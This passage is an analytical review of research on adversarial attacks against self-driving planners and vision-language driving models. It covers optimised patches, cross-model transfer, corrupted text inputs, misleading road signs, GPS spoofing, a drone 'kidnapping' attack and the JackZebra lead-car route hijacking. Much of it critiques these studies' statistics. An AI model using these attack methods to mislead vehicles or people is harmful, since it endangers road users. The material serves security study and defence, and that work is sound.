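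The abrupt switch gives an optimiser no gradient to follow. Bouzidi and colleagues therefore designed their attack using a weighted average of all the candidate paths:

$$\hat{\tau} = \sum_{v} \operatorname{softmax}(\beta\, \ell_v)\, \tau^{(v)}$$

Each path τ<sup>(*v*)</sup> has a score ℓ<sub>*v*</sub>. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and a higher β gives more weight to the best-scoring paths. The weighted average of the paths changes smoothly with the scores, so the optimiser can push it in a chosen direction. In the tests, the planners still picked the single highest-scoring path.

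The attack rewards three kinds of behaviour: driving far ahead with little sideways movement, drifting sideways, and braking abruptly. In digital tests that changed the front camera's pixels directly, it raised collision rates to between 25.8% and 50.7%, depending on the planner.

Bouzidi and colleagues also tested an adversarial patch, which they call physical, though they pasted it onto the images and did not print it. They placed it on other vehicles in the scene and used one pattern for every image. The attacker had full access to the planner. The table shows the share of scenes in which the planned path caused a collision, first for one recorded drive, or log, and then for the wider set of logs:

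| Planner | One log: no patch | One log: random patch | One log: optimised patch | All logs: no patch | All logs: random patch | All logs: optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 16.7% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 8.3% | 8.3% | 25.0% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 16.7% | 16.7% | 25.0% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 8.3% | 8.3% | 33.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

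On the single log, the patch doubled DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 16.7% to 33.3%. Every rate for that log is a multiple of one twelfth, which suggests that it contained about 12 scenes. If so, collisions rose from two to four with the patch and to three with the random patch. The paper reports that the random patch left collision rates unchanged on all four planners, but its table shows that DiffusionDrive's rate rose.

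No planner left the road or drove the wrong way on this log, with or without a patch. The attack caused only collisions, even though its objective also rewarded drifting sideways.

The results over all logs are a better guide because they cover many more scenes. The patch reduced DiffusionDrive's overall driving score, which combines safety, progress and comfort, by 13.4% over all logs, compared with 18.5% on the single log. GTRS-Dense's score fell by 3.3% over all logs, compared with 26.2% on the single log. DiffusionDrive still had about ten times as many collisions with the patch as without it, while GTRS-DP had barely more.

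The tests were open-loop and used NAVSIM, a benchmark that calculates what would happen if a car followed the planned path through a recorded scene. These planners had no separate safety rules to check a path after choosing it. Wong and colleagues found in 2025 that such rules can cancel a steering attack, and Bouzidi and colleagues recommend adding a safety filter after the planner chooses a path.

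### A success rate of 100% with no extra collisions

On the single log, a patch of random texture had a reported success rate of 100% against GTRS-Aug. The planner's collision rate was 16.7% with and without the patch, and its driving score fell by 0.01%.

The published figures are consistent with counting an attack as successful on a log if the driving score falls at all. Under that rule, the success rate with one log can only be 0% or 100%. The random patch slightly raised the scores of GTRS-DP and GTRS-Dense, and its success rate against both was 0%.

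The same problem affects the results over all logs, where the random patch was counted as successful 42% to 55% of the time. Against GTRS-Aug, the random patch had a success rate of 47.8%, close to the optimised patch's 50.7%, although the optimised patch more than tripled the collision rate. Against GTRS-DP, the optimised patch had a higher success rate of 61.2% but added only 1.3 percentage points to the collision rate.

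A success rate that counts any worsening can exaggerate the effect of a harmless attack and hide the difference between a weak attack and a dangerous one. The collision rates, with the random patch as a control, show that difference much more clearly.

### Patches against three vision-language models

Bouzidi and colleagues assumed full access to the planner. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, used a black-box attack on three vision-language driving models, which differ mainly in how they connect images to language:

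- Dolphins lets its language model draw directly on features of the image and describes the scene in ordinary sentences.
- OmniDrive converts image features into a form its language model can read, and its answers include three-dimensional positions.
- LeapVAD first lists critical objects, such as pedestrians and traffic lights. It then decides what to do with a fast process based on experience or a slower process that reasons about the scene.

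The researchers placed patches on advertising panels in the CARLA simulator. In one scene, a car approached a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h and passed a bus shelter with a patch on it. In the other, a car drove along a motorway at 85 km/h, with a concrete barrier to its right and a patch on a roadside billboard.

Because the models give answers in different forms, the attack compared the meaning of each answer with a target sentence:

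$$L = 1 - \frac{e_{gen} \cdot e_{target}}{\lVert e_{gen}\rVert\,\lVert e_{target}\rVert}$$

A separate language network converts the model's answer and the target sentence into lists of numbers, *e<sub>gen</sub>* and *e<sub>target</sub>*. The loss approaches zero as the two texts become closer in meaning. The target sentence at the crossing was that the driver should accelerate because the road was clear, and on the motorway it was to turn right to exit. The optimiser tried small random changes to the patch and moved it towards those that lowered the loss, using about 6,000 queries per patch.

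The table shows how often the models recommended the dangerous action. The rates without a patch cover both scenes:

| Model | Crossing, with patch | Motorway, with patch | Without patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1% | 79.2% | 3.8% |
| OmniDrive | 71.8% | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| LeapVAD | 68.4% | 81.7% | 6.3% |

The researchers call these experiments closed-loop, but they measured success by the recommendation in each sampled frame. They do not report crashes or whether a car that followed the recommendations would have left its lane.

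The patches also changed how the models described the scene. LeapVAD's descriptions included the pedestrian in 94.6% of frames without a patch and 48.2% with one. With a patch, the model recommended the dangerous action, accelerating, in 68.4% of frames. If the two figures measured with a patch cover the same frames, the model described the pedestrian and recommended accelerating in at least 16.6% of them. Restoring its ability to detect the pedestrian might therefore not restore safe decisions.

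Fernandez and colleagues conclude that filtering over several frames would not help, because the errors lasted an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive samples, taken half a second apart. The longest average, 7.8, comes from the motorway scene, where the patch became visible at 80 metres. A car at 85 km/h covers that distance in 3.4 seconds, which allows only seven samples. Unless the car slowed down, the persistence figures are too high.

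The bus-shelter patch also succeeded far more often than a larger patch tested in *CHAI*, and the difference is unexplained. To compare signs with ordinary patches, Burbano and colleagues optimised a patch with full access to another vision-language model, LLaVA-1.6. That patch covered 5.5% of the image but misled the model about where a drone should land in only 10% of cases. The bus-shelter patch succeeded about 70% of the time without any access to the models' internals, although it covered only 5% to 7% of the image's width at the key moment, which for a square patch is less than 1% of the image's area. The tasks and models were different, so the results do not contradict each other, but they leave it unclear how large a patch has to be to work.

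### Transfer between models

An attacker beside a road does not know which model an approaching car uses. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether a patch for one of the three models would also mislead the others. They recorded drives in the same two CARLA scenes and ran the images through each model, with five trials for every combination. The table gives the success rates at the crossing:

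| Patch designed for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

Every patch worked on every model more than half the time. On the motorway, patches tested on a model other than the one they were made for succeeded in 61.7% to 74.3% of cases. A single patch optimised for all three models succeeded in 63.5% to 69.8% of cases. For these three research systems, not knowing the model would make an attack only slightly less effective.

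The paper summarises these results as transfer rates of 73% to 91%, where a transfer rate is a patch's success rate on a new model divided by its success rate on the model it was designed for. By that definition, the LeapVAD patch has a transfer rate of about 100% on OmniDrive (72.1 divided by 71.7), but the paper gives 85%. The success rates in the table are easier to interpret.

The LeapVAD patch misled OmniDrive more often than it misled Dolphins, and OmniDrive's patch was more effective on LeapVAD than the Dolphins patch was. These results cast doubt on the explanation offered by Fernandez and colleagues. They suggest that patches transfer best between Dolphins and LeapVAD because both process images with networks from the CLIP family, which learned from pairs of pictures and captions, while OmniDrive's network is a different variant.

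Comparisons between the designs are also uncertain because the same group reported different results for OmniDrive in two studies. In the transfer study, OmniDrive was the most vulnerable to its own patch at the crossing, at 84.4%. In the 2026 comparison, its figure was 71.8%, below that of Dolphins, in what appears to be the same scene. Five trials per combination are too few to settle which design is safest.

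### Altered reasoning and altered driving

Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonBreak*, tested how closely a vision-language model's written explanations are connected to its driving. This matters because people may take an explanation as evidence of how an attack worked. They tested Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5, two NVIDIA vision-language-action models that output both a short line of reasoning and a path for the car.

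Their attack corrupts the model's text input, for example with random capital letters, scrambled words or spelling errors. It is not a physical attack, and it leaves the camera images unchanged. The researchers compare the corrupted text to errors from speech recognition or other software that handles a passenger's instructions. Their results are still relevant to physical attacks because they show whether changing a model's reasoning also changes its driving.

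In the open-loop tests, they kept trying different corruptions until one worked or they ran out of attempts. In the closed-loop tests, they used a single random corruption at each step. The table gives the success rates, with ranges for the different parts of the reasoning that they measured:

| Result | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning altered, open-loop | 83.6% | 42.2% |
| Path altered, open-loop | 33.6% | 11.5% |
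| Reasoning altered, closed-loop | 48–62% | 40–44% |
| Path altered, closed-loop | 72% | 48% |

The reasoning was easier to alter in the open-loop tests, and the path in the closed-loop tests. The tests define success differently, so their success rates are not directly comparable, but small path errors can build up in a closed loop.

Changes in reasoning were only weakly correlated with changes in the path. When an attack altered Alpamayo 1's reasoning in the open-loop tests, the predicted collision rate was 0.9 percentage points lower than with clean text. When an attack altered the path, the rate rose by 5.8 points to 15.6%. Counting altered explanations as successful attacks can therefore greatly overstate the danger. It could also miss attacks that change the path but barely change the explanation.

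Teymoorianfard and colleagues also gave the models malicious instructions in clean, correctly spelled text, which both models largely ignored. GPT-4o responded differently to the signs in *CHAI*, which suggests that a model trained for driving may be less likely to follow stray instructions. The evidence is indirect because the text did not come from a sign in the camera image.

### A sign that changes a turn

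The outcomes in these studies are mostly immediate failures: driving towards pedestrians, hitting the vehicle ahead or steering into a barrier. The motorway patch's target, "turn right to exit the highway", sounds like a navigation instruction, but a concrete barrier stood where the exit would have been. Alpamayo 1.5 accepts navigation commands, and corrupting them worked about as well as corrupting its other text. Teymoorianfard and colleagues describe the effect as altered paths and reduced safety, not as wrong turns.

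One of the signs in *CHAI* came closer to changing a car's route. In a scene where DriveLM had correctly chosen to brake, a "Turn left" sign made it choose a left turn instead, and its explanation cited the traffic signal and road markings. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of English and Spanish ("Turn izquierda") had the same effect. In another scene, DriveLM chose to turn left despite a real stop sign.

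These are individual examples, and Burbano and colleagues' success rates do not show how often a sign can cause a turn, because they either combine several target actions or cover only the command to proceed. Pedestrians were crossing in the first scene, so the turn could have caused a collision immediately. The model chose its action from recorded images and was not driving a car to a destination. Boloor and colleagues had already used painted lines to make a simulated car take a different turn at one junction. In 2026, Sun and colleagues attacked the driving models SimLingo and TCP with the aim of changing a whole route.

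## The 2026 study that redirected cars to another destination

Before Sun and colleagues, other researchers had led vehicles to the wrong place while the vehicles moved normally. Some misdirected human drivers with false satellite-navigation signals, an attack that did not involve a camera. Others used printed patterns to draw a small drone away from the person it was following. That attack worked through a camera, but the drone flew in a laboratory, where there were no junctions or traffic rules.

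### Wrong turns from a false position

A GPS receiver calculates its position from satellite radio signals, and the civilian signals are not encrypted. A transmitter near the car can overpower them with false ones, which is called GPS spoofing. If an attacker moves the reported position at random, the driver easily notices, because the navigation software soon directs them to turn where there is no road.

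Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *All Your GPS Are Belong To Us*, looked for false positions that lead to believable instructions. In their example, a visitor drives from New Jersey to the Empire State Building. As the car leaves the Lincoln Tunnel, the attacker shifts its reported position to a nearby street. The software calculates a new route from there, but the driver follows it from the car's real position. If the real streets offer the same turns at about the same distances, every instruction makes sense and the driver arrives at a different destination.

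The attacker therefore needs two routes of the same shape on one map. Zeng, Shu and colleagues had already proposed searching for them in an earlier workshop paper, *A Practical GPS Location Spoofing Attack in Road Navigation Scenario*. In 2018 the team tested its search on 600 recorded taxi trips, half in Manhattan and half in Boston. It found at least one usable wrong route for every trip, with an average of 335 per trip. When the attacker could shift the position again during the trip, the average rose to 3,507.

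Sending a driver to a chosen place was harder than keeping the driver from reaching the intended destination. Zeng and colleagues divided the area around each trip into squares 500 metres wide and counted how many a wrong route could reach. In Manhattan, wrong routes could reach a median of 70% of the squares within 500 metres of the original route, 47% within 1 kilometre and 20% within 2 kilometres. They calculated that an attacker willing to accept any of three squares within 2 kilometres had a 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% chance of reaching at least one. This assumes the squares are independent, but neighbouring squares share roads, so having three options would often help less than the calculation suggests.

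Two of the researchers then tried the attack on their own car, at night on nearly empty suburban roads in China. One drove and followed Google Maps exactly, while the other ran the attack from the back seat. The first drive took nine minutes and ended at the chosen place, 2.1 kilometres from the original destination. The second took five minutes and ended 2.5 kilometres from it. The driver knew about the attack, so the drives showed only that the false instructions came in time for each turn.

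The team tested whether drivers would notice by asking 40 people in the United States and China to drive through real cities in a simulator. It told them that they were testing the usability of driving software. Thirty-eight followed the instructions to every wrong destination. The researchers also considered passengers of self-driving cars, but a person drove in both the simulator and the road tests.

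A vehicle can check its GPS position against inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and turning. In *Security of GPS/INS based On-road Location Tracking Systems*, Narain, Ranganathan and Noubir examined whether an attacker could falsify a vehicle's path or destination while someone monitored both GPS and the inertial sensors. They found destinations that an attacker could reach without raising an alarm, because city road networks repeat patterns. A right turn after 200 metres produces much the same inertial readings on one street as on another. Their spoofing system also adapted the false signals to traffic, traffic lights and stop signs.

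### A drone led away by another drone

Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023), in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, attacked a very small drone that follows people. Its neural network estimates the person's position from each camera image, and the drone flies to keep the person in the middle of the picture. If the network wrongly places the person a metre to the left, the drone moves left.

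The attacker is a second drone carrying printed patches. Each patch is meant to make the network output a particular false position when held at the right place in the victim's view. The attacker's software compares the victim's current position with the desired one, chooses the patch and place that should move the victim towards it, and flies the attacking drone there. *Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same group, had optimised a single patch together with its position in the image and tested it on a public model and dataset. Using several patches gave the attacker more control. In digital tests with up to ten target positions, three patches produced much smaller errors than one, and five were little better than three.

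For the flights, the researchers wanted the victim to follow a smooth curve that swung half a metre to either side. They measured its average distance from that curve:

| Flight | Average distance from the attacker's path | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Person, no attacker | 0.57 m | 0.25 m |
| Attacker, no person | 0.47 m | 0.24 m |
| Attacker and person | 0.34 m | 0.22 m |

A victim that followed a person, with no attacker present, was only 10 centimetres further from the curve than one that had only the attacker to follow. The best result came with both present, because in the second half of that flight the person drew the victim away from the attacker and happened to walk where the attack was meant to send it. Hanfeld and colleagues point out the person's influence, which weakens the result, and attribute the large errors to drag from the patch, which kept the attacking drone slow.

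They claim that the method could give an attacker full control of a drone, but their flights support only the more modest claim that a drone carrying a patch can distract the victim drone from the person it is following. They also never flew the attacking drone with a blank sheet, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the printed pattern and how much from having another object in view. The 2026 study of cars has the same gap.

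### A lead car that watches the car behind it

In JackZebra, the system from Sun and colleagues, an attacker's car drives in front of the victim with a screen on its back that could pass for a mobile advertisement. Ma and colleagues had already used a patch on the back of a car to cause a crash or a needless stop. But JackZebra changes the pattern on the screen as the two cars drive, and the attacker wants the victim to keep driving safely to another destination.

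The attack targets an end-to-end driving model that steers mainly by its front camera. The model also receives GPS points along its intended route, which the attacker does not alter. The screen therefore has to override correct route information at every junction.

The attacker prepares a small set of patterns in advance, each meant to make the model steer left or right by a certain amount or keep straight. Sun and colleagues went beyond expectation over transformation by running a second optimisation alongside the first. This second optimisation searched, within set limits, for backgrounds and navigation signals that would make the pattern fail, and they then strengthened the pattern against those cases. They also used street images and GPS data from the area where the attack would take place.

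In the study's gray-box setting, the attacker has the model's weights or a similar model. A black-box attacker has to reuse patterns made for another model. The attacker never sees the victim's planned route or its outputs, and has to judge a pattern's effect by watching the car.

This observation makes a long diversion possible. Suppose a pattern is meant to keep a car straight but leaves it pointing 2° to one side. After 100 metres the car is 100 × sin 2° ≈ 3.5 metres off its line, about the width of a lane. A sequence of patterns fixed in advance would let errors like this build up until the victim left the road or escaped. In JackZebra, a camera on the back of the lead car tracks the victim. Throughout the drive, the software estimates how far the victim is from the attacker's route and which way it is heading, then shows the pattern that should bring it back. Lane centring works in the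 same way, except that here the correction comes from outside the car and follows the attacker's route.

With feedback, no single pattern has to be accurate. In one example, the victim was supposed to turn left at a junction and the attacker wanted it to go straight. When the victim began to drift left, the lead car switched to a pattern for steering slightly right. The victim went straight through the junction, and the lead car returned to the pattern for driving straight.

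The lead car also has to keep the victim within the traffic rules. It stops at red lights and stop signs and switches off the screen while it waits, so the victim behaves normally. When the road is clear, it sets off again, adjusts its position in front of the victim and resumes the attack.

### Results on 39 routes

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, reported simulator tests against one vision-language-action driving model, SimLingo. A later revision added a physical trial and tests against TCP, which Wong and colleagues had attacked in 2025.

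The researchers took 13 routes at random from Bench2Drive, a set of driving tasks for the CARLA simulator. From the start of each one they drew three alternative routes, with one, two and three junctions, on which the car had to go a different way from the original at every junction. This gave 39 routes for the attacker. A hijacking succeeded if the car came within about 6 metres of the attacker's destination before a time limit, for example 10 minutes. The results with SimLingo were:

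| Junctions | Average length of route | Successful hijackings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 m | 12 of 13 |
| 2 | 134.6 m | 12 of 13 |
| 3 | 175.4 m | 10 of 13 |
| All routes | 126.0 m | 34 of 39 |

The attack also succeeded on 34 of 39 routes with TCP. These rates are high for a closed-loop test in which the models kept receiving their real route.

The attack covers short distances, although Sun and colleagues describe it as "long-horizon". At 30 km/h, a car covers the average three-junction route in 21 seconds. The road tests of GPS spoofing lasted minutes and ended more than 2 kilometres from the driver's destination. The simulator results don't show whether a lead car could keep influencing the car behind it for minutes if other drivers pulled in between them or a traffic light separated them.

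The researchers attribute the lower success rate on longer routes to the victim car, which keeps trying to return to its own route and becomes harder to redirect as it gets further away. This is plausible, but two extra failures are too few to establish it. If four failures fell at random among 26 routes, two groups of 13 would differ by at least two failures about 59% of the time.

The figures also fit a simpler explanation, in which every junction carries the same risk. With a success rate of 12 in 13 at each junction, the expected rate over three junctions is:

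$$\left(\tfrac{12}{13}\right)^3 \approx 0.79$$

That is about 10 of 13 routes, which matches the observed result. Over ten junctions, the same risk would lower the success rate to about 45%. This is only a rough estimate because the 39 routes share 13 starting points, so they are not independent.

Two of the five failures with SimLingo occurred because the simulation software crashed, which was unrelated to the attack. In the other three, the attacker's route included a turn sharper than 90 degrees. At one of these, a 135-degree right turn, the lead car showed its strongest pattern for turning right. The victim began to turn but could not complete it, and both cars stopped in the junction. A failed hijacking can therefore cause the needless stop that other attacks are designed to cause. The researchers suggest that an attacker could plan a detour around such junctions.

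The first version of the paper also reports how far each car followed the attacker's route, but the figures for three-junction routes conflict. The average distance is 173.6 metres, or 99% of the average route length, yet the average share of the route followed is 85.1%. Both could be right only if the cars failed on routes about 12 metres long, which is hardly possible with three junctions. The count of successful hijackings does not depend on these figures.

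### How normal the driving was

Sun and colleagues compared a hijacked car with the same car when the attacker's route was its intended route, to judge whether the hijacked car would attract attention. The car ran none of seven red lights in either case. It broke the rules at two of five stop signs when hijacked and at none when driving normally.

Both violations happened at stop signs, where each car has to stop at the line in turn. The victim stopped behind the lead car but did not stop again when it reached the line. The researchers compare this to the rolling stops that human drivers make. It is still a traffic violation, which the attack was designed to avoid, and anyone watching the junction could see it.

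The perfect result at red lights is weaker evidence than it looks. The lead car had stopped with its screen off, so the victim was driving normally behind a car that blocked its way. There were also only seven cases. If hijacked cars ran a third of all red lights, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing no violations in seven cases.

The paper reports that the hijacked car also drove more smoothly, averaging 43.62 hard brakes (decelerations of more than 3 metres per second squared) compared with 97.46 in normal driving. On routes averaging 126 metres, 97 separate hard brakes would mean one every 1.3 metres. The figures would make more sense if the software counted every moment of hard deceleration, so that one long brake added many to the total. "Steer reversals" average about 0.2 and range from 0.01 upwards, so they must be a rate, not a count.

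As the researchers acknowledge, a car would also be expected to drive more smoothly behind another car that keeps a steady distance. A fairer comparison would have put an ordinary lead car in front of the normally driven victim too. The researchers did not test whether passengers notice a diversion. Because the GPS signal is genuine, a passenger checking a phone map would see the car leaving its route, whereas a spoofed map shows the driver a false position.

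### Rain, low sun and traffic

The researchers picked one of the 39 routes at random and repeated the attack in 14 combinations of weather and light. The victim car followed the whole route in 11 of them. The attack failed in heavy rain at both noon and sunset, when water blurred the victim's view of the screen. It also failed on a cloudy evening with a low sun. As the lead car turned at the junction, sunlight reflected off its back and changed the colours of the pattern.

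The attack succeeded on the same route in light, medium and heavy traffic. The density of the heaviest traffic is unclear, because the paper's text gives four vehicles per lane and its table gives eight. These tests show that the attack can still work when conditions change, but one route is not enough to show how often it would. The screen was also simulated, and a real one would have to be bright enough to be visible in sunlight.

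### The pattern or the car in front

In every JackZebra run in the simulator, a car drove ahead of the victim along the attacker's route while its screen showed a pattern meant to turn the victim. Sun and colleagues report no runs in which the lead car drove the same route with a blank screen, so it is impossible to tell how many victims turned because of the pattern and how many followed the car in front.

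The victim car may simply have followed the car ahead. Driving models learn from recorded drives, in which the car ahead often goes the same way, and a vehicle directly in front hides part of the junction. However, a useful driving model must regularly turn a different way from the car ahead, and both of these models had route information showing when to do so. If a blank screen had led the victim to the attacker's destination on 3 of the 39 routes, the patterns would account for nearly all of the 34 successes. If it had done so on 25, they would account for far fewer. Earlier studies included this kind of control. Zhou and colleagues drove past a plain white billboard, and Bouzidi and colleagues tested patches of random texture.

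The failure in low sun is the best indirect evidence that the pattern mattered. In that single run, the victim had a clear view of the lead car and the main change was in the colours on the screen, yet the victim stopped following. The failures in heavy rain are weaker evidence because the rain obscured the lead car as well as the pattern.

When the researchers tested a defence that smoothed the camera image to weaken strong artificial patterns, successful hijackings on one-junction routes fell from 13 to 9 out of 14. The drop suggests that the pattern was necessary on some of these routes. In the nine remaining successes, the patterns may have survived the smoothing, or the victims may have been following the lead car. The results for this test are out of 14 one-junction routes, although the rest of the study had 13.

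The researchers take the success with TCP as evidence that their patterns transfer between models. The two models work very differently, and patterns often lose much of their effect on a model they were not designed for, so the identical score of 34 out of 39 is surprising. It could mean that the patterns transfer unusually well, or that the victims tend to follow the car ahead whatever is on its screen. Shared obstacles, such as the very sharp turns, could also have helped make the two totals equal.

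The TCP result is also hard to reconcile with Wong and colleagues' 2025 tests, in which a GPS-based rule blocked steering attacks on TCP. JackZebra leaves the GPS signal intact, so the rule should have returned the car to its own route. Both results could be correct if the rule was inactive in the JackZebra tests, or if the routes mostly avoided places where it applies.

### The toy car

According to the paper's summary, evaluations in "simulated and real-world scenarios" showed a high success rate. The researchers ran the real-world evaluation indoors with a DonkeyCar, a toy-scale self-driving car. They had programmed it to go straight, and the screen in front of it showed a preset sequence of patterns.

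This trial tests whether a pattern on a real screen, seen through a real camera, can turn a small vehicle, and earlier research on cars gives good reason to think it can. But the car was not following a route to a destination, so the pattern did not have to override navigation commands that changed from junction to junction. The trial also used a preset sequence, which left out the feedback that distinguishes JackZebra from earlier attacks. JackZebra has been shown to correct a victim's course over several junctions only in the simulator, where the researchers control the screen, the camera and the road. A test on a full-sized car would add the vehicle's other sensors, real sunlight on the screen and a much greater distance between the two vehicles.

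### How far the attack was new

Sun and colleagues present JackZebra as the first system to hijack the route of a vision-based driving model. But in 2019 Boloor and colleagues described an attack that would "stealthily lead the car along a target path of the adversary's choice", and their painted lines changed a simulated car's turn at one junction. The revised JackZebra paper cites the drone kidnapping study and the patch attack by Ma and colleagues, but not the 2019 paper or the work on GPS spoofing by Zeng and colleagues and by Narain and colleagues.

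The paper also makes the narrower claim that its attack is the first long-term, vision-based hijacking launched from another vehicle to bring a car to a chosen destination. None of these earlier studies contradicts that. The painted lines were fixed at one junction and could not be adjusted if the car responded badly. GPS spoofing had already led drivers through several turns to a chosen place, but it did not mislead a camera. The attacking drone moved with its victim and responded to the victim's position, but the goal was a short curve in open space, not a destination on a road network.

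## How an immediate failure differs from a compromised route

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues define a system-level failure as a departure from a vehicle's functional or safety requirements. A car that runs a stop sign breaks a safety requirement, while one that obeys every sign but takes its passenger to the wrong address breaks a functional one. Most physical attacks aim to break a safety requirement. A route hijacker wants the car to keep driving safely, because a crash would end the diversion.

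The two aims differ on six points:

| | Immediate failure | Route hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome optimised | A wrong output or movement, such as a missed sign or a bent path | A drive that matches the attacker's route |
| How long influence must last | Usually a few seconds at most | The whole diversion, including every junction |
| Feedback from the victim | Usually unnecessary, since most patterns are fixed in advance | Used to correct the car's course over several junctions |
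| Traffic violation | Often the aim | Unwanted, because it may end the drive or attract attention |
| Measure of success | Missed detections, steering errors, collisions or other infractions | Arrival close to the attacker's destination |
| Who could notice | Driver, passengers and other road users, often at once | Anyone, or any software, that compares the car's position with its route |

An attacker who wants a crash can accept almost any large error, but a hijacker needs the car to follow a particular path. In the junction tests by Boloor and colleagues, painted lines could cause an infraction in each scenario the researchers illustrate. But for one of the six route changes, they found no lines that made the car take the chosen exit cleanly.

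The two studies of hijacking treat traffic violations differently. If a car ran a stop sign on its way to the attacker's destination, Boloor and colleagues would count the attack as a failure, while Sun and colleagues would count it as a success and report the violation separately.

Sun and colleagues also measured how well the victim responded each time the lead car changed its pattern. SimLingo's steering moved in the intended direction after 73.3% of changes, compared with about half expected from random steering, so a single pattern gave only loose control.

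Feedback can make up for wrong responses. If a diversion needs five correct responses, each with an independent 73.3% chance, all five would occur in only 21% of attempts. If the lead car could detect a wrong response and retry once, each step would succeed with probability 1 − 0.267² ≈ 0.93, and all five would succeed in about 69% of attempts. Sun and colleagues did not compare simulator runs with and without feedback, so the real benefit is unknown.

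### One score for two kinds of failure

The usual simulator scores can hide the difference between a dangerous drive and a diverted one. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, each infraction multiplies the score by a penalty, such as 0.60 for hitting another vehicle or 0.70 for running a red light. The driving score also includes the percentage of the route that the car completes:

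$$DS = R \times \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

*R* is that percentage, *p<sub>j</sub>* is the penalty for one type of infraction, and *n<sub>j</sub>* is the number of times it happened.

Suppose a car completes its route but hits another vehicle and runs a red light. Its score is 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. A second car commits no infractions but takes a wrong turn 42% of the way along its route. CARLA ends a run when a car strays more than 30 metres from its route, so this car also scores about 42. Distinguishing the two failures requires the separate record of infractions and deviations.

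Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, published records of this kind for two driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser. They ran closed-loop tests in CARLA on a 1,130-metre route with dense traffic, and simulated three attacks on the camera signal:

- Sound waves that disturb the camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture.
- Electromagnetic interference that puts coloured strips across the picture.
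- Small digital changes that make an object detector report objects that aren't there.

None of these attacks is a printed or displayed patch, but the results show how an attack can make a drive fail without changing its route. In the 36 reported attack runs, which used different settings, the car collided or ran a red light in 29 and never strayed more than 30 metres from its route. With continuous blur, Transfuser collided 11 times and ran three red lights, and its driving score fell from 100 to 0.13.

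Six of the attacked cars got stuck or ran out of time before the end of the route. Sahu and colleagues give only one result for each setting, and Interfuser ran out of time even without an attack, after covering 74% of the route. The results are therefore better evidence of the kinds of failure than of how often each occurs.

### What each extra junction does to the odds

A hijacker has to succeed at every junction, whereas an attacker who wants a crash somewhere on the journey has to succeed only once. If every junction carries the same independent risk as SimLingo's one-junction routes, the chance of a successful hijacking falls from 92% at one junction to 79% over three and about 45% over ten. The table compares the expected number of successes at that rate with the results for both models:

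| Junctions | Expected successes | SimLingo | TCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 of 13 | 12 | 13 |
| 2 | 11.1 of 13 | 12 | 11 |
| 3 | 10.2 of 13 | 10 | 10 |

Extra junctions instead help an attacker who wants a crash. If an attack had only a 1 in 13 chance of causing one at each junction, it would have a 1 − (12/13)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 55% chance of causing at least one over ten junctions.

The estimate for ten junctions is very uncertain, however. Twelve successes in 13 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 99.8% for the true success rate at one junction, which becomes about 1% to 98% over ten. TCP's one-junction result, 13 out of 13, would imply that a hijacking never fails over any distance, but its results on longer routes contradict this.

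Sun and colleagues also attribute some failures across the two models to problems unrelated to the patterns, namely simulator crashes, red lights and traffic that disrupted the lead car's position, and roads too narrow for the two cars. If the one failure with SimLingo at a single junction was a simulator crash, the attack worked in all 12 valid runs.

The junctions may not be independent either. The calculation suits risks that recur at every junction, such as a traffic light separating the two cars, but some victims may be easier to lead than others. If 12 of 13 cars would follow the lead car anywhere and one never would, the expected result would be 12 of 13 at any distance. Chance alone would still produce 10 or fewer successes about 7% of the time, so the three-junction results do not rule out that possibility.

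### A wrong turn and a journey that never ends

A single wrong turn, like those caused by Boloor and colleagues' painted lines, falls between the two aims because it compromises the route but probably delays the passenger by only a few minutes. To create a lasting diversion, an attacker has to overcome each new attempt by the vehicle to reach the original destination.

A car can also fail to complete its journey without taking a wrong turn. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for harmless objects that would make a planner too cautious. Their program placed virtual boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians and vehicles around a car without blocking its way, then checked whether the planner abandoned a manoeuvre it could have made safely.

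The program found nine flaws in the planners of Apollo and Autoware. Eight could keep the car from reaching its destination, seven of them by making it stop permanently. The ninth caused an emergency stop. The program gave each planner the true size and position of every object, so errors in camera or other sensor data could not explain the results.

Most of the flaws came from safety rules that were stricter than the situation required. Autoware, for example, kept at least 1.2 metres between the car and obstacles, so a car a little over 2 metres wide would not drive between two objects unless they were more than about 4.35 metres apart. In a simulator running the complete driving system, the car stopped about 10 metres before two cardboard boxes that were entirely off the road. It was still stopped about 30 minutes later, and the researchers confirmed from the code that it would never move.

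Wan and colleagues also drove a real car past a box and a rubbish bin in a car park and ran the recorded lidar data through Autoware. The software detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame. Because a person was driving, the experiment did not test whether the software could actually stop the car.

In another simulator test, Apollo abandoned a lane change because a car was following closely behind. Its planner treated that car as though it were in the empty adjacent lane, so the victim missed its best route. Wan and colleagues argue that the following car could repeat this on every new route and the victim might never arrive, but they tested only the lane change, not a whole journey. The attacker would travel with the victim, as in JackZebra, but could only prevent certain turns and could not choose the destination.

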